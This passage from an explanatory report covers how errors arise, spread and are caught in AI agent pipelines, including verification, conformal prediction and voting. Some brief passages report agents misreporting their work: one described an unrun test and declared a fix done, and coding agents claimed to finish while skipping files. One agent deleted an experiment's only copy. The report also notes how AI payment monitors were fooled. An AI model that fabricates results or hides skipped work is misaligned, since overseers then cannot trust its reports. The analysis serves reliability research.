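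Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. A software agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked, whereas a terminal task often provides neither signal. A language model judged whether the agents noticed their mistakes. Software agents overlooked them in 76% of cases but usually solved the task anyway. Within software and within computer use, agents that noticed a mistake were at most 2 percentage points more likely to recover than those that didn't. Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the study did not test it directly, and software and terminal tasks also differ in other ways.

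The 588 failures without a labelled mistake make up 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe them as building up gradually. An agent might make a series of defensible choices, each slightly worse than the alternative, until it runs out of time. The question of where such a failure began may have no useful answer, and the study's findings about first mistakes don't cover these runs.

### Short errors with lasting effects

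In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These figures imply that agents often return to correct steps after a mistake rather than continuing to make mistakes until the end, since the step after a wrong one was correct 59.6% of the time in the software runs and 41.9% of the time in computer use.

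Suppose the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. This gives a chain with two states, correct and wrong. If $\pi$ is the long-run share of wrong steps in software, then

$$\pi=0.030\,(1-\pi)+0.404\,\pi\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi=\frac{0.030}{0.030+0.596}\approx 4.8\%$$

After a wrong step, the agent has a 59.6% chance of making a correct one next, so a run of wrong steps lasts $1/0.596$, or about 1.7 steps, on average. The actual share of wrong steps was 4.3% (737 of 17,117), close to the chain's prediction. For computer use, the chain predicts that 11.2% of steps will be wrong, in runs averaging about 2.4 steps, and the actual share was 10.9%.

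The wrong steps therefore don't last long, and the lasting harm comes from the state they leave behind. If an agent deletes a file it needs later, the file is still missing even if the next 20 steps are sensible. In one recorded run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and went on to complete its task, so the run counted as solved.

In ChainSWE, an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents had to fix several bugs in the same software, one after another. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct version each time, but only 36.5% when they had to work with the code left by earlier fixes.

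Short errors also help explain why failures are hard to spot at the end. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct (83.5% in one of their figures). About four-fifths of the steps in runs with a mistake were correct, so a step chosen at random would usually have looked correct too. Inspecting the last step is therefore a poor way to tell whether a run succeeded.

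The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. Suppose 12% of all steps belong to hard tasks, where each step has a 40.4% chance of being wrong regardless of the other steps, and all remaining steps are correct. A step that follows a wrong one must then belong to a hard task, so it is wrong 40.4% of the time, while a step that follows a correct one is wrong 3.0% of the time.

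Real runs are less extreme, since 46% of the software runs contained a mistake, but differences in difficulty could still explain part of the jump. Experiments that inject mistakes into an agent's history, such as the running-total task, are better evidence that one mistake causes others.

### A small model trained to find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues asked six general-purpose models to find the first mistake in runs from TRAVERSE. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software, finding it in 26.8% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did best in computer use, with 32.3%. On the much shorter biology runs, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. The models were often close. In software, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. An engineer can work with an answer that close, but someone who wants to undo one particular action needs the exact step. These models are older than GPT-6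 Astra and the others in *ReplayRCA*, and newer models may do better.

The models also had opposite biases when the task was only to detect whether a run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the software runs that contained mistakes, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no labelled mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the runs with mistakes.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, which has 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 of the labelled software and computer-use runs. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels and had it write an explanation for each step, and Scout first learned to imitate these explanations. In a second stage, Scout wrote its own analyses, and reinforcement learning rewarded accurate ones. For a run that contained a mistake, the reward was

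$$r=0.7\,R_c\,R_i+0.3\,v$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout marked as correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps it marked as incorrect, and $v$ is 1 if its verdict on the whole run was right and 0 otherwise.

If the reward averaged the two shares, Scout could get 0.5 by marking every step correct and finding no mistakes. Multiplying them gives 0 instead. But the product is also 0 until Scout catches a real mistake, so early in training it could give the model nothing to learn from. The verdict term provides some reward before then.

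Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general models. It could also find them in biology runs, although its training had included none. The researchers also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. Selecting the attempt that Scout rated highest gave these success rates:

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Chosen by Scout | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
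| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer use) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% |

The single attempts in the table are by Claude Opus 4.6. On the biology benchmark, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, but that benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro amounts to about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, another agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% in single attempts, so the gain over the best single agent in the comparison is 1.2 points. Choosing among attempts also requires running all of them, about five per task on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench Verified. This selection tests whether Scout can recognise a successful run, which is easier than finding the step where an unsuccessful one went wrong.

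## What can be proved about the size of an error

Scout's success rates are estimates from a sample of test runs and may not hold for the next case. A guarantee is proved from stated assumptions and holds whenever they are true. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, uses the error on a separate test set to measure how a model will do on unseen data. It warns that this measure can mislead under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the test data.

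A bound is a proved upper limit on either the size of an error or its probability. A guarantee that a thermometer is never off by more than 2 degrees limits the size. A guarantee that at most 1% of a thermometer's readings are off by more than half a degree limits the probability, but one of those readings could still be off by 50 degrees.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Interval bound propagation follows a range of inputs through a network at once. It calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit from the ranges of that unit's inputs. A negative weight swaps the two ends of a range, and a ReLU turns a negative end into zero.

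Suppose both inputs of the "exclusive or" network lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$. The sum minus 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The output $y=h_1-2h_2$ can't be lower than 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 or higher than 1.2 − 2 × 0 = 1.2. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which nobody could test one by one.

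The true range of the output is only 0.8 to 1. The calculated range is wider because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated, although both depend on the same sum. $h_1$ is lowest when the sum is 0.8 and $h_2$ is highest when the sum is 1.2, so the two can't happen together. In a simpler case, two units both equal $x$, where $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, this effect can make ranges that are already too wide even wider at each layer.

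A loose bound is true but may be useless. If the output has to stay above 0.5, a lower limit of 0.4 doesn't prove that this network meets the requirement, even though it does.

### Straight lines and separate cases

Linear relaxation gives tighter limits by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. The difficulty is a ReLU whose input $z$ can fall on either side of zero, because its graph then has a corner. The method encloses the graph between two straight lines. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2,

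$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ 0.5z+0.1$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Write $s$ for the sum of the inputs, so that $z=s-1$ and $y=s-2h_2$. The upper line gives $h_2\le 0.5s-0.4$, and therefore $y\ge s-(s-0.8)=0.8$. The two occurrences of $s$ cancel, which can't happen with intervals. The lower line gives $y\le s-2\alpha(s-1)$, and how good this limit is depends on $\alpha$:

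| Method | Proved range of the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Lines with $\alpha=0$ | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Lines with $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.8 to 1 |

The last range is exact. In larger networks, even the best choice of lines may not be tight enough, and a verifier can then split the problem into cases. Here, $h_2=0$ and $y=s$ if $s$ is at most 1, and $y=2-s$ if $s$ is more than 1. Neither case contains a corner, so the verifier can solve both exactly. Branch and bound repeats this, splitting only the cases that the current limits don't settle. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. But 50 units that could each be on or off can require up to $2^{50}$ cases, or about a quadrillion.

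Transformers are even harder to bound tightly, because attention multiplies quantities that both vary with the input. The graph of a product is curved, so a flat plane fits it poorly. According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), the resulting gap at each layer leads to false alarms, where the calculated limits break a requirement that the actual output meets. Several planes would fit more tightly, but carrying them all through the network would take exponentially more time.

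### How large a network can be

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 16 regular sets of problems, and the 2026 edition had 24. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. It also won in 2025.

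The 94% success rate is partly due to the choice of problems. Almost a third of them concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Input numbers | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| An image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
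| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

The difficulty depends on the range of inputs as well as the number of parameters, because a narrower range leaves fewer units undecided. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel vary. Even so, Llama 3.1 405B has almost 3,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition.

Splitting into cases seems to account for much of the progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for violations and then tried linear relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544 properties. It ran without a graphics chip, so the comparison makes splitting look somewhat more helpful than it is.

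Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

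A verifier needs a precise region of inputs and a precise requirement on the output. Its proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region, and proving that a label stays the same doesn't show that the label was right. The verifier may also have bugs. In a competition between verifiers, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers, so a requirement that is only narrowly met in the proof may not hold on the machine that runs the network.

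For a language model, even stating the region a proof covers is difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens, so a proof has to use some structure in the set of texts it covers. Requirements such as "never gives harmful advice" don't have an agreed mathematical form either.

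*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves upper limits on the error for single blocks of language models such as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. An automated search for bad cases supplies a lower limit, so the true worst case lies between the two. The median time was about 1.4 minutes for each text sample and block. Limits for single blocks don't give a useful limit for the whole model if each later block can magnify the error it receives, as in the error recursion.

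### When a network steers a machine

A network that controls a car or a drone affects its own later inputs. Reachability analysis follows every possible course of events by repeating a short procedure:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give for any state in the set.
3. Use the machine's equations of motion to bound where those commands could take it before the next command.
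4. Check the new set against the unsafe states, and repeat from step 2.

The analysis proves safety if no set contains an unsafe state before the time limit. The slack that loosens intervals is worse here because each step's slack carries into the next. Suppose a cart is within 1 metre of its target and the controller moves it back by half its distance at each step. After ten steps, the cart is at most a millimetre from the target. If the analysis treats the position and the command as unrelated, it must allow for a cart 1 metre away being moved another 0.5 metres in the wrong direction. The range therefore grows from ±1 metre to ±1.5 metres after one step and ±58 metres after ten. To avoid this, practical tools carry forward formulas that connect the command to the position.

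Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues compared four such tools in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). In one problem, a car whose cruise control is a network with five layers of 20 units follows another car that suddenly brakes. All four tools took less than four seconds to prove that the car would keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. No tool proved that a docking spacecraft would stay below its speed limit for 40 seconds for the full range of starting speeds. The spacecraft seemed stable in simulations, but the set of possible states calculated by one tool, CORA, grew out of control. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded when the researchers halved the range of starting speeds.

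A tool's failure to find a proof is weak evidence of danger, because another tool may find one. For a small drone, CORA found a proof in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, and JuliaReach found none. The controllers were small, with at most 1,000 units each.

The guarantee applies only to the equations used to model the machine. In a pendulum problem, three tools modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, modelled continuous updates and found a starting position from which the controller fails. The analyst must specify the equations, the starting states, the unsafe states and the time limit, and the proof doesn't cover anything left out. A proof about the Cruise robotaxi would not have covered the dragging unless somebody had included a trapped pedestrian in the model.

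### Adding up small chances of failure

Limits on probability are often easier to combine. Suppose a pipeline has 20 stages, and each fails in at most 0.5% of runs. In 1,000 runs, each stage then ruins at most 5, so together they ruin at most 100. If two stages fail in the same run, the total is lower. This is the union bound, which also gave the earlier limit of $np$ for a team of agents:

$$P(F_1\text{ or }F_2\text{ or}\dots\text{or }F_n)\ \le\ P(F_1)+P(F_2)+\dots+P(F_n)$$

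where $F_k$ means that stage $k$ fails. The result here is 20 × 0.5% = 10%, however the failures depend on each other. If they were independent, the chance would be 9.5%, and if all the stages always failed together, it would be 0.5%. The bound loses little when failures are rare and independent, but with a failure rate of 5% per stage it would be 100%, which is useless.

As with the team of agents, the bound holds even when errors cascade, because only the first failure in a run counts. Engineers therefore need only define failure for each stage and measure how often the stage fails on correct inputs, provided that the test inputs resemble the correct inputs in the running pipeline. The bound doesn't limit the harm from a failure, and it doesn't cover accidents in which every part works as designed.

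Engineers usually estimate the stage rates from tests, which adds uncertainty. For 95% confidence that all 20 rates are below 0.5%, each stage would have to pass about 1,200 random tests without a failure, or 24,000 in total. Testing the whole pipeline would take only 29 random runs without a failure to give the same confidence that the pipeline fails at most 10% of the time. The union bound is therefore most useful when engineers already have good records for the separate stages or can't safely test the whole system.

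### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a range, or a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth. It works with any model, however opaque. Suppose a program predicts delivery times, and its owner has 99 past deliveries that played no part in its training:

1. For each delivery, calculate the miss, meaning the difference between the predicted and actual times.
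2. Sort the misses by size and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 12 minutes.
3. For every new delivery, give the prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

This range contains the true time with a probability of at least 90%. The reason is that the new miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 misses, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than 12 minutes. In general, for $n$ past cases and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the owner uses the miss at position

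$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, so that every order of old and new cases is equally likely. The owner has to specify $\alpha$ and a way to score misses, and needs past cases with known answers. The guarantee doesn't limit how far off the other 10% of predictions can be.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a system can reach 90% coverage by covering every familiar case while failing on the unfamiliar ones. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, found such a gap when they forecast the quality scores of 50 AI agents. The target was 80%, but for 15 agents with volatile scores, the forecast ranges contained the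 later score only 64.6% of the time. Calibrating those agents separately raised this to 80.4% but made the ranges 22% wider. The paper's counts of poorly covered agents are inconsistent, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful.

*PASC* (2026) points out that a guarantee for each stage of a pipeline isn't a guarantee for the whole. If each of three stages produces prediction sets that contain the correct answer 90% of the time, the union bound ensures only that all three sets are right at least 70% of the time. Raising each stage to 96.7% restores 90% overall, but makes the sets at the easy stages needlessly large. The alternative is to calibrate on complete runs, scoring each run by the largest of its stage scores. A single threshold then covers all the stages, and the usual proof of coverage applies. This method requires past runs for which the correct answer at every stage is known.

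### When something changes upstream

The guarantee can fail as soon as new cases stop resembling the old ones. Suppose the delivery program's predictions become ten minutes too long because another team fixes its own model, as in the earlier example. A range of plus or minus 12 minutes will then miss many deliveries, although nobody has changed the program or its calibration.

*C-GRPO* (2026) gives a theorem that coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.25, coverage of 90% can fall to 65% but no lower. The owner has to know the distance to use this limit, and it is hard to measure for complicated data.

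Detecting a distribution shift isn't enough to predict its effect. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared eight supply-chain tasks during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight went through the same temporal shift, but the loss of coverage ranged from less than 1% to more than 70%. Standard indicators detected a shift in every task but hardly correlated with the size of the loss.

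Adaptive conformal inference corrects the range as results come in. After each case it updates the permitted failure rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next range. When the developers of one agent released a new version, the ranges that Gao and colleagues calculated widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed again over two days. The method needs to learn the true answers quickly, and it guarantees the long-run average, not the coverage just after a change.

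*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) presents a method that monitors each stage separately and gives no range when a stage seems to need retraining. Its coverage still fell from 0.84 to 0.80 in one comparison, against a target of 0.9, though most other methods did worse. Shifts in the upstream stage were especially damaging.

### Inherited and fresh uncertainty

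Sometimes an engineer wants the typical spread of a result instead of a limit. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. If $X$ is the output of one stage and $Y$ the output of the next, the law of total variance states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid X]\bigr)}_{\text{inherited}}+\underbrace{E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr]}_{\text{fresh}}$$

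The inherited part is the variation in $Y$'s average as $X$ changes. The fresh part is the variation that would remain if $X$ were known. Suppose a program predicts the number of guests at a dinner, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4, and a kitchen program orders three bread rolls per guest. The kitchen program also makes errors in predicting appetite, with a standard deviation of 5 rolls. The inherited variance is $(3\times4)^2=144$ and the fresh variance is 25. The total is 169, so the standard deviation is 13 rolls, while someone who tested only the kitchen program would expect 5.

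Gao and colleagues propose two simpler rules for combining the standard deviations in a pipeline of two agents: $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$ if the errors are independent, and $\sigma_1+\sigma_2$ in the worst case. For the dinner these give 6.4 and 9, both below 13. The rules leave out the factor of three by which the kitchen program amplifies the error it receives, so even the worst-case rule isn't an upper bound when a stage amplifies error.

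For real networks, the intrinsic and inherited parts of an error rarely have a formula. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (Péron, Calafiura and colleagues, 2025) studies a pipeline that reconstructs particle paths. One network discards unlikely links between detector signals, and the next scores the links that remain, so a small change in the first can remove a link. The researchers ran the first network 100 times with random units switched off and passed every result to the second. The spread of the final scores estimates the inherited part. (The paper puts the labels "intrinsic" and "propagated" on the wrong terms of the formula.) The method requires choosing a source of random variation, and its estimate doesn't include errors that all 100 runs share.

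### A repair rate that left out the detector

*Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) examines AIBugHunter, a system that finds and repairs security flaws in software. AIBugHunter's developers had tested the detector and the repair model only separately. The detector found 86% of flaws (its recall), and the repair model fixed 44% of the flaws it received.

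In a set of 879 flawed pieces of code, the detector would flag 756, and the repair model would fix 333 of those. The system as a whole therefore fixes 38% of the flaws, not 44%. In general,

$$\text{overall repair rate}=\text{repair rate}\times\text{recall}$$

if repairs never introduce new flaws. The error gets worse if the same detector then checks the repairs, as in the pipeline that Mezzi and colleagues model. Of the 423 flagged pieces that are still flawed, it would miss 14%, or about 59, and pass them as clean. If it raised no false alarms, the system would report 392 successes out of 756, or 52%. Together with the 123 flaws that the detector never flagged, about 182 flaws would leave the pipeline marked as safe.

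The recall of 86% may not hold for other software either. Mezzi and colleagues collected 2,328 recall figures from 115 publications on AI flaw detectors. The figures ranged from 7% to 100% and averaged 74%. When they simulated AIBugHunter with recall anywhere in that range, the overall repair rate fell between 3% and 47%. The 47% exceeds 44% only because of random variation in the simulation. The 3% reflects the worst detector in the literature, so it is a poor forecast for AIBugHunter. With average recall, the system would fix about 33% of flaws.

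## Stopping errors before they spread

An engineer who can't trace or bound every error can still try to catch errors before another part of the system uses them. In the museum example, the agent copied the time of a lecture as 6 pm instead of 7 pm, and anyone could have corrected the mistake until the printed invitations were mailed. Engineers mainly use four measures. They run a step several times and take a vote, check work when one part hands it to the next, test results against the environment, and save earlier states so the system can return to them.

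### What a vote can remove

Suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the programs are:

$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3\approx0.7\%$$

A chain of 100 such steps succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 0.6% if a single program handles each step.

Now suppose that one percentage point of each program's 5% error rate comes from a common cause, such as a misprint in the question. In 1% of cases, all three programs are wrong together. In the other 99%, each program errs independently about 4% of the time, so the majority is wrong in about 0.5% of those cases. The majority is therefore wrong in about 1.5% of all cases, twice the earlier figure.

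| Voters | Wrong majority, all errors independent | Wrong majority, one point shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |

Adding voters soon removes almost all of the independent errors, but the wrong majorities never fall below the 1% that all the programs share.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ moves, and the researchers required every one of them to be right. Their system, MAKER, repeats four steps for each move:

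1. Give a language model the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and ask only for the next move and the position it leads to.
2. Discard the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and ask again.
3. Collect answers until one has three more votes than any other.
4. Pass the winning position to the next call.

If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and has only one wrong competitor, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

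$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a single model would have practically no chance of finishing. A lead of two votes reduces errors to about one in a million steps, so a perfect run would still happen only about 35% of the time. A lead of three reduces them to one in a billion, which makes a perfect run 99.9% likely. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead only one vote larger.

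The method requires at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Meyerson and colleagues kept the cost down by using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

The method depends on tiny steps. If a model erred on 1% of moves and had to produce 1,000 moves at once, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, so correct answers would hardly ever form a majority. Small steps also keep earlier mistakes and irrelevant text out of the model's input.

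Discarding suspect answers mattered mainly because it reduced shared errors. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, but this happened less often when the researchers discarded badly formatted answers instead of repairing them. The error rate also rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens, but this was a less serious problem because such answers were rare.

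Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong answers the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. It therefore placed disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was disk 2. Two groups of wrong answers contained this illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which helped the right answer win.

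The main objection is that the task suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained a complete strategy, and the program could compare answers by exact match. Cognizant's announcement of the result, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes it as flawless execution of "a known plan". Voting would not have caught a mistake in that plan. The strategy works only for an even number of disks, so with 19 disks the models could have agreed on every move and still built the tower on the wrong peg.

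Meyerson and colleagues have begun to address this with a version that also uses voting to decide how to divide a task. In preliminary tests, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of six-digit ones. However, a program can easily compare answers to multiplication problems, which isn't true of most reports or business decisions.

### When voting barely helps

Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only marginally in their running-total task. They had Gemma 3 12B give several answers on each turn without writing out its reasoning, and took the most common one. Step-by-step reasoning worked much better, even though they chose the number of answers so that voting used about as many tokens.

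One possible explanation is that the model often made the same mistake in every answer. Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, even if it is wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of success to 23%. MAKER's models could also write out a short analysis and never received a long history. Voting can therefore correct occasional mistakes in a step the model can usually do, but it can't replace the ability to do the step.

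Using different models does not eliminate shared mistakes, because their errors are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Some of that agreement came from flaws in the test, so not all of it is evidence of shared error.

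The effect on a checker follows from a short formula. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 10%, the probability that both are wrong on the same input is 1% if their errors are independent and 4.2% if the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this probability from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it from 4.2% to 2.9%.

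In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used 15 open models and read each one's verdict on a claim from its activations. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer choosing a checker should usually care more about its accuracy than about who made it. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

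They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. One can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both answer no to the first question and yes to the second, their answers are consistent and the test doesn't detect the error.

### When agents exchange their reasoning

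Agents can also read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. This can correct a wrong answer, but it can also mislead an agent that was right. If a share $a$ of answers is right at first, and the exchange corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $m$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,c-a\,m$$

If the exchange corrects 30% of wrong answers but makes 5% of right answers wrong, agents that start at 80% accuracy gain 2 percentage points. Agents that start at 90% lose 1.5, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. In the earlier comparison, agent teams that debated did only slightly better than single agents.

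An exchange seems to help when it brings in new evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models that rechecked their own reasoning without new information failed to improve or got worse. The models did better when they had outside feedback or answered separate questions about the facts. The paper also cites a study in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of tasks, because the evidence could reach an agent by another route, whereas chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. By contrast, the agents that Xie and colleagues misled with a false notice may have had nothing to check it against.

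If a system uses both methods, it should collect the votes before the exchange, because agents that have read the same persuasive mistake no longer vote independently.

### Checks that bring new evidence

A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ mean that the first and second checks miss an error, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)$$

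Two independent checks that each miss 20% of errors together miss 4%. But if the second check misses 80% of the errors that get past the first, together they miss 16%, so the second check adds little.

A checker can easily miss an error when it starts from the same false premise as the maker. A checker who compares the museum's invitation with the agent's notes, however carefully, will find 6 pm in both and approve it, but would find the mistake at once by opening the calendar. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors used a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes.

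An agent can also accept another agent's guess as fact when work is handed over. In one recorded run, a team of agents was repairing a fault in the plotting program Matplotlib. One agent ran a test that opened a window and waited for someone to click in it, which nobody did. The agent still described what clicking would show, reported that the fault was fixed, and added that the output was "just an example". The planning agent then declared the repair tested and ended the task. Requiring a record of a completed test would have stopped this error, but checking only that the report was clear and consistent would not have. The lineage layer for agent teams can apply the stricter check to individual claims by consulting outside sources.

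Asking a model to check itself is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on every turn, the Gemma models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. A separate model trained to find the first mistake, such as Scout, avoids some of these problems but still relies on the transcript.

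The environment is often a better source of evidence, because a failing test or an error message doesn't depend on what the agent believes. But agents respond best to obvious signals. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, agents noticed 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. In another, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have finished or didn't mention the skipped files. Software that counts the files an agent has opened would catch this, but asking the agent might not.

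Tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Reading back a saved value shows whether the save worked, but not whether the agent chose the right value. A program can also pass its tests after the agent has deleted something that no test checks. If someone changes the program after testing, the results no longer apply to the version that is used.

### Saved states and acts that nobody can undo

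A saved state, or checkpoint, lets a system return to a point before an error. This works well for files and databases that the operator controls. A checkpoint doesn't detect errors, so something else has to trigger the return. If the error is in the plan, the agent may repeat it after the return.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can't recall a letter or email it has already sent. It can even make matters worse, because the agent's restored history no longer contains the act. For example, an agent that paid an invoice after the checkpoint may pay it again.

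The same problem arises when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, because to the agent this looks like a failed payment. In UndoBench, a 2026 test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. In another benchmark, adding such keys to every change reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Language models make this harder because they may word the second request differently, which would change a key calculated from the wording.

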